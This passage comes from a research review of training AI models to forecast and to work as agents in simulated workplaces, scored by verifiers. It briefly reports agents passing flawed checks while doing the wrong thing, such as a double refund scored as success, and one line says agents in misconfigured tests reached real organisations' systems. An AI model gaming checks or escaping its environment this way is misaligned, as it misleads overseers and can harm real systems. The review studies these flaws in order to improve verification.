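Turtel and colleagues encountered this overconfidence before Bereket and Leskovec had explained it. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One forecast gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 or more times at a press event. Removing the division lowered the share to 7.9%, but some answers then began switching into Chinese mid-sentence or breaking up into fragments. They added penalties for stray foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations, which made both problems less common but did not eliminate them.

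Their best forecaster combined seven forecasts for each question and was trained with ReMax, a related method that subtracts a learned baseline from each reward but doesn't divide the result. On 1,265 Polymarket questions it scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the same model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price at the time of each forecast. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap to the market. In a simulation that bought or sold one share on every question, at a cost of one cent per trade, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit if its forecasts reflect some information that the price doesn't.

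In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score without the division to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 5,120 machine-written questions. Another language model settled each question by reading later news, so some of the recorded outcomes may be wrong. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and reduced its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose Brier score was 0.211. The untrained model was a weak baseline, barely better than answering 50% every time. The comparison includes only Qwen models, so it doesn't show how far the trained model remains from the Metaculus crowd.

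Mantic started with a stronger model and better evidence. Its research agents first gathered material on each of about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" The model being trained, gpt-oss-120b, then read a summary and described several scenarios, each with its own likely timing, and a tool turned these into a probability. The test used a rescaled log score that gives 0 for answering 50% to every question and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. However, a forecaster who answered 18.8% to every question, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, nearly half the trained model's score.

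When Mantic trained the model without the research and the scenario tool, the model's score rose by only 3 points instead of 7 and never reached the untrained model's score with them. The trained model was also useful in combination with other models because it made different mistakes from theirs. The best mixture of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.

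### Training the search as well

A model that reads only prepared evidence can't learn to look for better evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web, open pages and request financial data during training, with filters to remove information from after the forecast date. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. They kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, and hid the price from the model.

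The paper's headline result is that the trained model beat every leading model tested. On 265 held-out questions, it scored 0.254 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either model.

The 0.002 difference between the two models is also far too small to distinguish from random error. In the 1,265-question test by Turtel and colleagues, a difference of 0.011 was just large enough to be statistically significant, and one of 0.010 was not. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 265 questions the threshold for significance would be about 0.023. That estimate is rough, because the error also depends on the models and questions being compared, but 0.002 is less than a tenth of it. Confirming such a small lead would take something like 35,000 questions. It is fairer to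 say that the small model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly 5% of the cost per question.

There is better evidence that training changed the model's behaviour. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as learning when to stop. The drop came mostly from the model repeating fewer searches after the filters had removed the results. Repeating fewer searches makes sense in an environment that blocks many pages, but it might be a disadvantage on the open web, where a second search often works.

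Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, an agent based on GLM-4.5-Air, to forecast each event on several dates. The training set had 1,028 events from the *Forecast-Dojo* news replay, with 3,965 forecasts to make. On each date, the model searches the replayed news and gives a probability for every option. The forecasts are all scored against the final outcome. This works because the Brier score rewards honest probabilities on each date separately, given the information available by then.

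On 230 later events, training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better) and accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.771. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Some or all of this gain may come from having more tasks rather than from returning to the same event, because the version with several dates also had nearly four times as many different tasks. Training on 3,965 separate events with one date each would show whether returning to the same event matters.

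Ye and colleagues also tried letting the model keep a notebook from one date to the next. With the notebook, the model scored 0.630, no better than when it started afresh on each date. They suggest this is because each forecast was rewarded separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that helped a later forecast.

To find out whether AlphaBet had become better at searching or at judging, they saved the articles that the model had found before and after training. They then gave both sets to several models that couldn't search, and also asked for forecasts with no articles at all. Lower scores are better:

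| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model, including two from other companies, did better with the articles that AlphaBet found after training, so its search had improved. But that gain was only 0.011 to 0.016. Using the same articles but replacing the untrained model with AlphaBet added about 0.06, roughly four-fifths of the total improvement. More than half of this advantage was there without any articles, when the untrained model did worse than giving every option the same probability and AlphaBet did slightly better. Much of what AlphaBet learned was probably how confident to be when it knew little.

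They also applied the OpenForecaster recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, which made the model worse on these events, at 0.765, but better on FutureX. Ye and colleagues note that the resulting model searched less, with 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4, because its training had used fixed evidence. The test's format may also have hurt it, because the model gave a probability only for the answer it rated most likely, and the researchers divided the rest equally among the other options, however unlikely some were.

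### The distance to the crowd

AlphaBet still does worse than the prediction market. On average, the market gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability AlphaBet did, down from about 2.1 times before training. (These ratios come from average log-score gaps of 0.399 and 0.726.) More capable general models also do worse than the market. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average Brier score 0.071 worse than the market price's.

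However, a system can forecast better than a crowd. In a piece published by Thinking Machines, Mantic claims that its system beat the combined community forecast in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting tournament. The system used ordinary language models that Mantic hadn't trained on outcomes, and it succeeded because of its research and the way it combined the results. The crowd it beat wasn't betting real money.

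When a question has a market, a model gains more from seeing the price than from training. When Afifi and colleagues showed all their models the price, the scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, close to the crowd's 0.189, and no model reliably beat the crowd. Hiding the price worsened the scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured. A trained forecaster is therefore most useful where no market exists, such as for predicting one retailer's delivery times.

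## What forecasting skill adds to open-ended work

An adviser helping the retailer decide on a second warehouse first has to think of the alternatives, such as enlarging the present site or paying for a faster carrier. The adviser then predicts the results of each option, weighs cost against speed as the owner would, and explains the recommendation. A forecasting reward scores only the predictions about the option the owner chooses, so a model gets no credit for thinking of the faster carrier.

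The reward also doesn't measure how well a system chooses what to forecast. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, claims in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions about the future. An accuracy score doesn't measure whether those questions were worth asking.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

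AI systems now predict about as well as very good human forecasters, at least on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate forecasting. But the institute, which runs ForecastBench, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It extrapolates from those to newer questions, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, mainly criticizes the use of this old baseline.

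ForecastBench also gives entrants the current price on questions that come from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had reliably beaten it.

Metaculus compares AI bots with people who forecast the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the bots' probability for the actual outcome and the professionals' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025, a team combining the ten best bots averaged −20.03, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.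 The bot team's average improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the two sides are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the spring runs from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

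AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about the next four months, which is too short for most decisions about warehouses.

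These results provide little evidence about the value of training on outcomes. The ten best-placed bot makers who responded to a survey after the spring tournament had all used GPT-5.2 or a later general-purpose OpenAI model in the final forecast. Their success mainly shows how well a strong general model can forecast with good research and a sensible way of combining forecasts.

### What carries over to other tasks

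Some evidence suggests that forecasting training improves calibration on questions that aren't forecasts. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster without search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test advanced science and a wide range of academic subjects. After training, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better on all three. A developer can use this to reduce false answers, for instance by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a confidence below 10%. It would help the retailer to know which figures in a report have low confidence.

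All three benchmarks use questions with known answers, so they resemble the training questions much more than a plan or a piece of advice. A model might assign low confidence to a rent figure and still fail to identify that the whole plan depends on it.

Even within forecasting, training on one question format may barely help with another. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, its score on questions where it had to name the answer rose only from −0.009 to 0.004 (higher is better). Training on 20,000 questions that required naming the answer raised it to 0.086. Part of that difference may come from where the questions came from, since the second training set and the test both used news articles.

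An adviser also has to turn probabilities into a decision. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, suggests this may now be harder than forecasting accurately. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing AI agents, offers rough evidence in a press release about 56 agents that bet on World Cup matches. It calculates that 68% of them would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. Rewarding only the forecast wouldn't correct this, because the reward wouldn't depend on the bet.

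Stair AI also reports that in 24% of bets the agents acted against the outcome their own reasoning most supported. Such bets can be sound. If an agent gives a team a 30% chance of winning and the market price implies 20%, the team is worth backing even though it will probably lose.

### Training on outcomes in one field

Training can also focus on the forecasts used in one kind of decision. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, has published results in medicine and supply chains. It sells this kind of training, so it has a financial interest in good results.

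*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) built forecasting questions from the notes of 702 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized intensive-care records. A language model read each patient's notes up to a random moment before discharge and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. The same model then answered them from the later notes. This produced 6,900 questions without hand labelling, although the model could have answered a question wrongly if nobody had clearly recorded the event.

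For supply chains, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, used a monthly index of disruption for 25 countries and 88 products. In October 2025, for example, the index for furniture stood at 0.53, and the question was whether it would rise by more than 0.35 in the following month. The model saw recent news and the latest index values. In both studies the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b with a log-score reward and compared Brier scores, where lower is better:

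| Forecaster | Clinical events | Supply-chain shocks |
|---|---|---|
| The average rate in the training data, every time | 0.200 | 0.095 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 0.199 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.145 | 0.079 |

Before training, the model predicted clinical events no better than guessing the average rate. Training made it useful, but its lead over GPT-5 is far too small to be meaningful. The 500 test questions also come from only about 50 admissions, so if one patient unexpectedly gets worse, several answers change together. The test therefore provides less independent evidence than 500 unrelated questions would.

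The supply-chain result is more impressive, because GPT-5 did worse than always predicting the average rate and the trained model did better. Of the 46 forecasts the trained model rated most likely, 16 came true, compared with 4 of GPT-5's top 46. The test covers only four months, when many countries and products were exposed to the same events. The main comparison also lacks an ordinary statistical model that predicts each index from its own past, so it's hard to know how much the news helped.

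Changes in the model's explanations suggest that it learned more about handling numbers than about reading news. An automated evaluator found that the share of answers starting from a base rate, meaning how often such events usually happen, rose from 9% to 50%. The share that linked the evidence to the outcome rose only from 67% to 70%. In the clinical study, a language model preferred the trained model's explanations in 84% of 50 comparisons. However, the same language model had written the questions and determined the answers, and clinicians' verdicts would be more convincing.

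Starting from base rates works well when the future resembles the past. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests this may fail for AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. It also gives the opposing view that these errors are one error counted many times, since different AI abilities tend to advance together.

### Predicting what a decision would cause

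One of the clinical questions is whether doctors will start a patient on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A model can answer this by learning when doctors use these drugs, without learning whether the drugs help. Patients who receive them may well die more often than patients who don't, because doctors give them to people who are already very ill.

The warehouse decision has the same problem. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some condition holds, for instance the chance that profit rises if the owner opens the second site. Suppose that demand in the far half of the country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that the owner has a good sense of which it is but the forecaster doesn't:

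| Demand | Chance that the owner opens the site | Chance that profit rises with the site | Chance that profit rises without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Weak | 20% | 20% | 30% |

In both rows, the second site lowers the chance of a rise in profit by 10 points. But if the owner opens it, demand is probably strong, so the correct conditional forecast is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%. If the owner stays with one site, demand is probably weak, and the forecast is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%. The second site therefore appears to add 20 points. If the owner instead ignored demand and decided by coin toss, profit would rise 45% of the time with the second site and 55% of the time without it.

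More training on outcomes won't fix this, because the forecasts of 60% and 40% are right answers to a different question from the owner's. They are perfectly calibrated, and they score better under a proper scoring rule than any others the forecaster could give without knowing demand.

The remedy is to forecast the result separately for strong and weak demand, then weight the two cases by how likely each is, using the same weights whatever the owner decides. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggest doing this with many factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI system. The method still fails if it leaves out an important factor that affects both the decision and the result. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they also did significantly worse on conditional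 questions than on ordinary ones.

Checking a causal forecast is difficult because only one of the options happens. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the outcomes. Scientific experiments also get around the problem. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene data, for example, laboratory workers had turned the genes down themselves, so a model trained to predict the results was learning the effects of an action. Its accuracy was modest, but it was checked on the question a researcher would ask. A retailer can't get the same kind of data, because it can't open warehouses at random.

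### Questions that resolve too late

If the owner wants to know about profits in 2035, nobody can score the forecast in time to use it. Researchers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent, since related probabilities must obey certain rules. For example, the chance that the retailer opens a second site and makes a profit can't be higher than the chance that it opens one.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the retailer will make a profit in 2035 and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. These probabilities add up to 110%, when they should add up to 100%. Someone who bet at those odds would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a profit and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor loses 10 cents whatever happens.

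Correcting the contradiction also guarantees a better score before the outcome is known. Lowering both forecasts by five points, to 55% and 45%, reduces the sum of their Brier scores from 0.41 to 0.405 if the retailer makes a profit, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

Chandak and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to OpenForecaster. Their paper's main text reports a 44% reduction in exploitable contradictions, but its detailed results and the researchers' post *OpenForecaster* both give 15%, so the lower figure is safer. Violations fell by 75% on a rule for two events both happening, but rose by 46% on the simple rule above, that the chances of "yes" and "no" must add up to 100%.

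Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. If a model wrongly predicts that demand will double, its forecasts for sales, staffing and profit could be perfectly consistent with one another and all too high. Earlier research found that more consistent models also tend to forecast better, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign. But that relationship might not hold if models were rewarded for consistency, because a model could satisfy the rule that the probabilities of yes and no must add up to 100% by answering 50% to every question.

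### Forecasts the length of a report

Chandak and colleagues leave out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A report on the warehouse might describe how rivals, fuel prices and customers will affect one another over several years. A grader could split it into separate predictions and average their scores, but adding easy predictions would then improve the result. One honest forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Adding nine honest forecasts of 99% improves the average to about 0.03 without telling the owner anything useful.

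A fixed list of questions would prevent the padding, but then the grader has already decided what matters. Vague statements such as "Rivals may respond aggressively" are hard to mark as wrong, and a grader who ignores them may be ignoring most of the report. An account that predicts the right result for the wrong reasons would be a poor guide for the owner's next decision, so the grader must also decide how to treat it.

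## Building a simulated workplace and checking its end state

Office work done on a computer is easier to grade than a long-range forecast because it leaves records. If an agent (a model that acts by using software) handles a refund for a retailer, a program can check the database moments later to determine whether the money was returned. If the retailer's systems are simulated, the program can then restore the original records for the next attempt.

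### A refund request in full

Suppose a builder wants to train an agent for the retailer's support desk. The environment needs five parts:

1. Records: tables of customers, orders, returns and refunds, filled with invented data.
2. Tools: the functions that the agent can call. Here it can look up a customer, read an order, open a return, issue a refund and add a note.
3. Company rules: customers may return a faulty item within 60 days, refunds go to the original means of payment, and the agent must compare the customer's postcode with the one on file before paying anything.
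4. A task: on 10 June a customer writes, giving her postcode, that the kettle she bought in May arrived broken. She wants to return it and have the money back on her card.
5. A verifier: a program that reads the records when the agent has finished.

The customer has bought two kettles, so the agent has to pick the right order. A correct solution changes the records like this:

| Record | Before | After |
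|---|---|---|
| Order 1041: kettle, $40, bought 12 May by card | delivered | return open |
| Order 1187: kettle, $40, bought 3 June with a gift card | delivered | delivered |
| Returns | none | order 1041, reason "faulty" |
| Refunds | none | order 1041, $40 to the card |

An end-state check compares the final records with those a correct solution would leave. Here the verifier gives 1 if order 1041 has the status "return open", one return with the reason "faulty" and one refund of $40 to the card, and 0 otherwise. The agent can take any route to that result. The check also meets *UI-Mate*'s minimum requirement for the starting and finished states.

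The check still fails some correct work and passes some incorrect work. If the return form offers "damaged on arrival" as well as "faulty", an agent that picks "damaged on arrival" has done the job, perhaps more accurately, but scores 0. Another agent confuses the two kettles and refunds order 1187 to the gift card. It then notices the customer's mention of May and handles order 1041 correctly, but never reverses the first refund. The retailer has paid twice, yet the agent scores 1 because the check covers only order 1041.

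The builder can accept both reasons and require that nothing else in the database changes. But applied strictly, that requirement would fail an agent for adding a harmless note to the order, so the builder has to decide which extra changes to allow. Comparing these records also can't show whether the agent looked up the postcode, because a lookup changes nothing. To check that, the verifier would need a log of the agent's tool calls.

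Requests that the agent should refuse cause a different problem, because an agent that does nothing will pass. If the kettle were a year old, for example, the correct final records would be the same as the starting records.

### Letting a model have the last word

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, report similar errors from Agent World Model, their system for generating environments. One agent had to add a session to an existing event, but it mistakenly created a duplicate event and put the session there. Every tool call succeeded, so someone reading only the log might have passed the agent, but the database showed that the original event hadn't changed. In another case, an agent had to create a routine and the environment malfunctioned. The database looked the same before and after, so a strict check would have failed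 the agent, although the log indicated that it had succeeded.

They solve this by giving both the check's findings and the log to a language model, GPT-5, which makes the final decision. They trained agents with each kind of verifier and compared them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. The 8-billion-parameter agent scored 55.5 when trained with a language model that judged only the log, 60.0 with code alone, and 65.9 with the combination. The combination also scored highest for the 4-billion and 14-billion models, though for the 14-billion model, code alone did no better than the language model alone.

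To test the judge's reliability, they had it mark 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1 gave differing verdicts on 9.2% of them, and Qwen3.5, an open model, on 23.7%. These figures measure how consistently a judge marks the same attempt. A judge that accepted the double refund every time would look perfectly reliable, and only a comparison with careful human marking would reveal the error.

Other parts of the reward can also train the wrong behaviour. Agent World Model gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and −1 for a badly formed tool call. Its format rules also require at least one successful call beyond listing the tools, and none of its tasks requires a refusal. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the leaderboard's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the format reward always favours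 using a tool.

### Generating environments automatically

An agent that trains in one shop may learn only that shop. When Wang and colleagues trained on just 10 environments, performance fell severely, and it improved as they went to 100 and then 526. Nobody wants to write hundreds of fictional companies by hand, so Agent World Model has GPT-5 write them in stages:

1. Scenarios. Starting from 100 popular websites, the model proposes other services, such as booking software for a vet. Filters keep the ones whose users mostly create, change and delete records, and drop near-duplicates. This leaves 1,000 scenarios.
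2. Tasks. The model writes ten for each scenario. One is close to the kettle request: find an order for a pressure cooker from the last six months, start a return because it is defective, and ask for a refund to the original payment method.
3. Database. The model designs only the tables that the tasks require. A task about cancelling an order, for instance, implies a table of orders with a status column. It then invents records that make every task possible from the start.
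4. Tools. The model first writes a specification and then the code. In pilot runs, writing the code for more than 30 tools in one go often produced tools that didn't fit together.
5. Checks. For each task, the model writes a program that compares the database before and after, with a description of what success and failure look like.

The median environment has 18 tables, 121 records and 35 tools. At each stage, the system runs the new code and sends any error message back to the model, up to five times. It accepts a database even if up to 10% of the tables or records fail to load.

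This catches code that crashes, but it doesn't establish that the tasks can be completed. When two language models inspected 100 of the finished environments, they found bugs in 74% and 83% of them and judged that the bugs blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks. During training, each of the three agents failed to solve 24% to 28% of the tasks even once. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are hard, but if the models' judgments about blocked tasks were right, around half of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible.

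Starting from the tools makes it easier to guarantee that tasks are solvable. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask a model to divide 100 fields into subfields, then into kinds of work, and finally into tools. For example, financial trading leads to options strategies, then to estimating volatility, then to a calculator for option prices. They discard tools that behave unreliably in tests, leaving 73,883 of the original 85,447, spread over 6,800 environments. Each remaining tool yields a small task with a known correct call, and chaining these tasks produces a longer one with a known solution. They built 79,925 tasks this way.

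*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests its tasks by having a strong model attempt them. Its system, SynthAgent, generates a person with a job to do, the steps of that job, and tools for those steps. It then rewrites the request to leave out important details, which the agent has to get by asking a simulated user. If the strong model leaves too many steps undone, the system discards the task. This removes broken tasks, but also sound ones that were too hard for the strong model. The system kept 15,096 tasks, with about four tools each.

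### Tasks that nobody could finish

Generated websites can look convincing and still not work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce 500 websites for organizations such as shops, banks and schools, with 6,842 tasks. They then searched for a way to complete each task by trying every available action from the first page, then every action from each resulting state, until they met the task's success condition or reached a step limit. The search found a solution for only 48.6% of the tasks.

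One of the failures was a request to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The site had four faults:

- There was no working route to the shopping cart.
- The mouse cost $24.99 in the list of products and $34.99 on its own page.
- The "Add to cart" button changed what the page showed but put nothing in the cart.
- The verifier looked for an order with the status "placed", and no button on the site could set that status.

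Even a perfect agent would have scored 0 before the repairs. The repair system added the missing route, copied the database's price to every page, made the button update the cart, and made the checkout button place an order. The search could then get from the home page to a confirmed purchase.

Four language-model inspectors look for such faults. They cover the site's structure, its content, contradictions between pages, and whether each task can be finished. Ordinary programs check links and data types. The system repairs faults in order of how much else depends on them and then rechecks the affected pages. It takes about 18 minutes per site:

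| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per site | 12.4 | 3.3 |
| Faults per site that block a task | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Tasks with a solution within the step limit | 48.6% | 94.8% |
| Tasks that human testers completed | 36.9% | 91.4% |

The simple programs alone raised the share of solvable tasks only to 53.2%, so most of the damage was in the workflows rather than in dead links. The 94.8% figure comes from the same kind of search that guides the repairs, so it could be inflated. A separately written search gave 92.9%, and replaying a sample of tasks by hand gave 91.7%. The researchers replayed the tasks themselves, but the gap between raw and repaired sites is so large that modest bias would hardly matter.

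The repairs improved learning. Zhang and colleagues trained a very small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, to choose among the links, buttons and fields on a page. With the full system, it completed 58.7% of tasks on unfamiliar generated sites. Without the inspector that tests whether tasks can be finished, the share of solvable tasks fell to 75.6% and the policy's success rate fell to 38.5%. On WebShop, a shopping simulation from other researchers, training on repaired sites instead of raw ones raised the success rate from 29.6% to 37.2%.

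They also rewarded progress within a task, which is risky if the site is broken but useful if it works. With Ψ as the weighted share of a task's conditions that the records currently meet, the reward for each action is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete}] + 0.5\,(\Psi_{\text{after}} - \Psi_{\text{before}}) - 0.2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{change rejected}] - 0.01$$

The kettle check has three conditions. If they count equally, opening the return meets two of them and earns 0.5 × 2/3 − 0.01, or about 0.32. The refund then completes the task and earns about 1.16. Cancelling the return would lose the credit for opening it, so the agent can't collect points by repeatedly opening and cancelling returns. When the researchers rewarded only completion, the policy's success rate fell from 58.7% to 42.6%.

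These results may not carry over directly to language models trained with GRPO. If the verifier is perfect, a task that every attempt fails mainly wastes compute under GRPO. If the verifier is imperfect, an impossible task can also do harm, because any reward is a verifier error and training will reinforce whatever behavior produced it. Such errors are more likely when the judge reads the agent's own account of its work.

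Some evidence also suggests that faulty environments can still be useful. The two inspectors in Wang and colleagues' study judged that about half the tasks in EnvScaler, a rival collection, were blocked. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained with EnvScaler scored 39.4% on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, against 33.5% for one trained with Agent World Model. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlapped with τ²-bench. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the EnvScaler model did much worse than the other.

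### Code or a language model behind the tools

In Agent World Model, code runs every tool. A builder can instead give a language model descriptions of the tools and have it make up their outputs. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this approach Simia. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o4-mini receives the tool descriptions, the history of the attempt and one example of a completed task, then writes the reply to each tool call. In one example, an agent requests a customer's details, but no customer file exists, so the language model makes up an email address, a street address and a date of birth that fit the conversation.

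The attraction of using a language model to imitate the workplace is that it can cover a wider range of settings. Li and colleagues argue that agents often fail at simple jobs in messy surroundings, that they need practice in many settings, and that coding each one takes too much engineering. Agent World Model's filters favour services built around a database, and it leaves out web browsing. Castellani and colleagues argue that language models can imitate more complex tools than generated code can run. Their option-price calculator is a poor example, since a few lines of code would compute its known formula exactly. Imitation is easier to justify for things no short program can produce, such as a colleague's reply to an email.

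A simulated database also has to keep track of earlier actions. Castellani and colleagues compared their imitating model's replies with those of working code on 161 tool calls, and 151 (94%) matched. If errors were independent, an agent that made ten calls would get all correct replies only 54% of the time (0.94 to the tenth power). Some mismatches were harmless, such as checking the login and other details in a different order, so the true figure is probably higher.

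With GRPO, the replies must also be consistent across attempts. If one attempt finds the kettle order and another gets "no such order" for the same request, the difference in their scores reflects luck. Lyu and colleagues therefore store each tool call with its reply, and reuse the reply when a later attempt makes an equivalent call. The store holds about 30 entries per task, small enough to fit in the model's instructions. But it matches calls only by the tool and the details supplied, and ignores what has happened since the reply was stored. Applied literally, it would still report order 1041 as "delivered" after the agent had opened the return.

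Without a database, there is also no end state to check, so SynthAgent uses a rubric. It gives credit for the share of steps completed and the share of necessary questions asked, but no credit if the agent does something forbidden. In Simia, o4-mini both simulates the environment and judges from the transcript whether the agent succeeded. Training one 8-billion-parameter model to imitate Simia's simulated transcripts raised its τ²-bench average from 23.8 to 49.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 51.0.

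Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches by keeping their tasks and tools but having GPT-5 imitate the replies. At all three model sizes, agents trained with the code scored higher on the Berkeley leaderboard, by 9.0, 13.4 and 2.5 points, and on τ²-bench. The comparison favours code in one respect, because every task came from a pipeline designed around databases, so it doesn't measure what imitation might gain from covering jobs that the pipeline can't produce.

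A builder can also combine code with a language model. On Zhang and colleagues' websites, code handles clicks, scrolling and typing, and calls a language model only for actions that change lasting records, such as placing an order. The model proposes the change, and a program rejects it if it touches the wrong fields or breaks the database's rules. This used 3,900 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, compared with 22,400 when a model imitated every step, and ran 1,820 attempts an hour instead of 210. Its records matched a reference run 96.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the full imitation. Without the program's check, the match fell to 88.2%. So a language model can keep fairly accurate records in this setting, and the stronger argument for code is that it uses fewer tokens and runs faster.

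### What an environment costs

Generating an environment is now very cheap. Agent World Model's stages cost a total of $57.09 per 100 samples, or well under a dollar for an environment with ten tasks. That total includes $23.74 for writing the tool specifications and only $2.21 for writing the checks. During training, GPT-5's final verdicts cost about $1.80 per update, which covers up to 1,024 attempts.

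Each of those attempts runs in its own copy of the environment with its own database, and the system restores the original records afterwards. This keeps attempts from interfering with one another, but the builder must also keep the agent from reaching anything outside the environment. In 2026, agents in misconfigured tests reached the systems of real organizations, so builders need to test the isolation before training.

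The computing for training can cost far more than the environment. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. Divided among the 64 or 128 attempts that Barber and Denain's interviewees described, that is $37.50 or $18.75 per attempt.

At that price, broken tasks are expensive. If the developer spends the full amount on every task and only 48.6% can be finished, each workable task costs about $4,940 in computing, compared with about $2,530 if 94.8% can be finished. A developer who dropped every task that failed its first batch of attempts would waste less, but would also lose some hard tasks worth keeping. The calculation supports spending much more than a dollar on building and testing an environment, which Mechanize also wants its customers to do. It applies only when attempts are long and the model is large. By contrast,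 Zhang and colleagues trained their tiny policy in about 3.2 hours on a single graphics processor.

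## Simulated businesses scored by their accounts

The check on a kettle refund grades one small job. The retailer's owner also wants someone to run the whole shop well, and nobody can write down the records a well-run shop should end up with. A simulated business instead uses its accounts as the verifier. The agent buys stock, sets prices, negotiates and waits for customers, and at the end a program reads how much money the agent has. This score needs no list of correct actions, but it misses anything the accounts don't record.

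### Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep. Trading went roughly like this:

1. The agent searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers.
2. It emails the wholesalers. GPT-4o writes their replies, using real information about each company.
3. The agent orders by email, and the goods arrive a few days later.
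4. It tells a second agent, which stands in for a worker at the machine, to stock the shelves, set prices and collect the cash.
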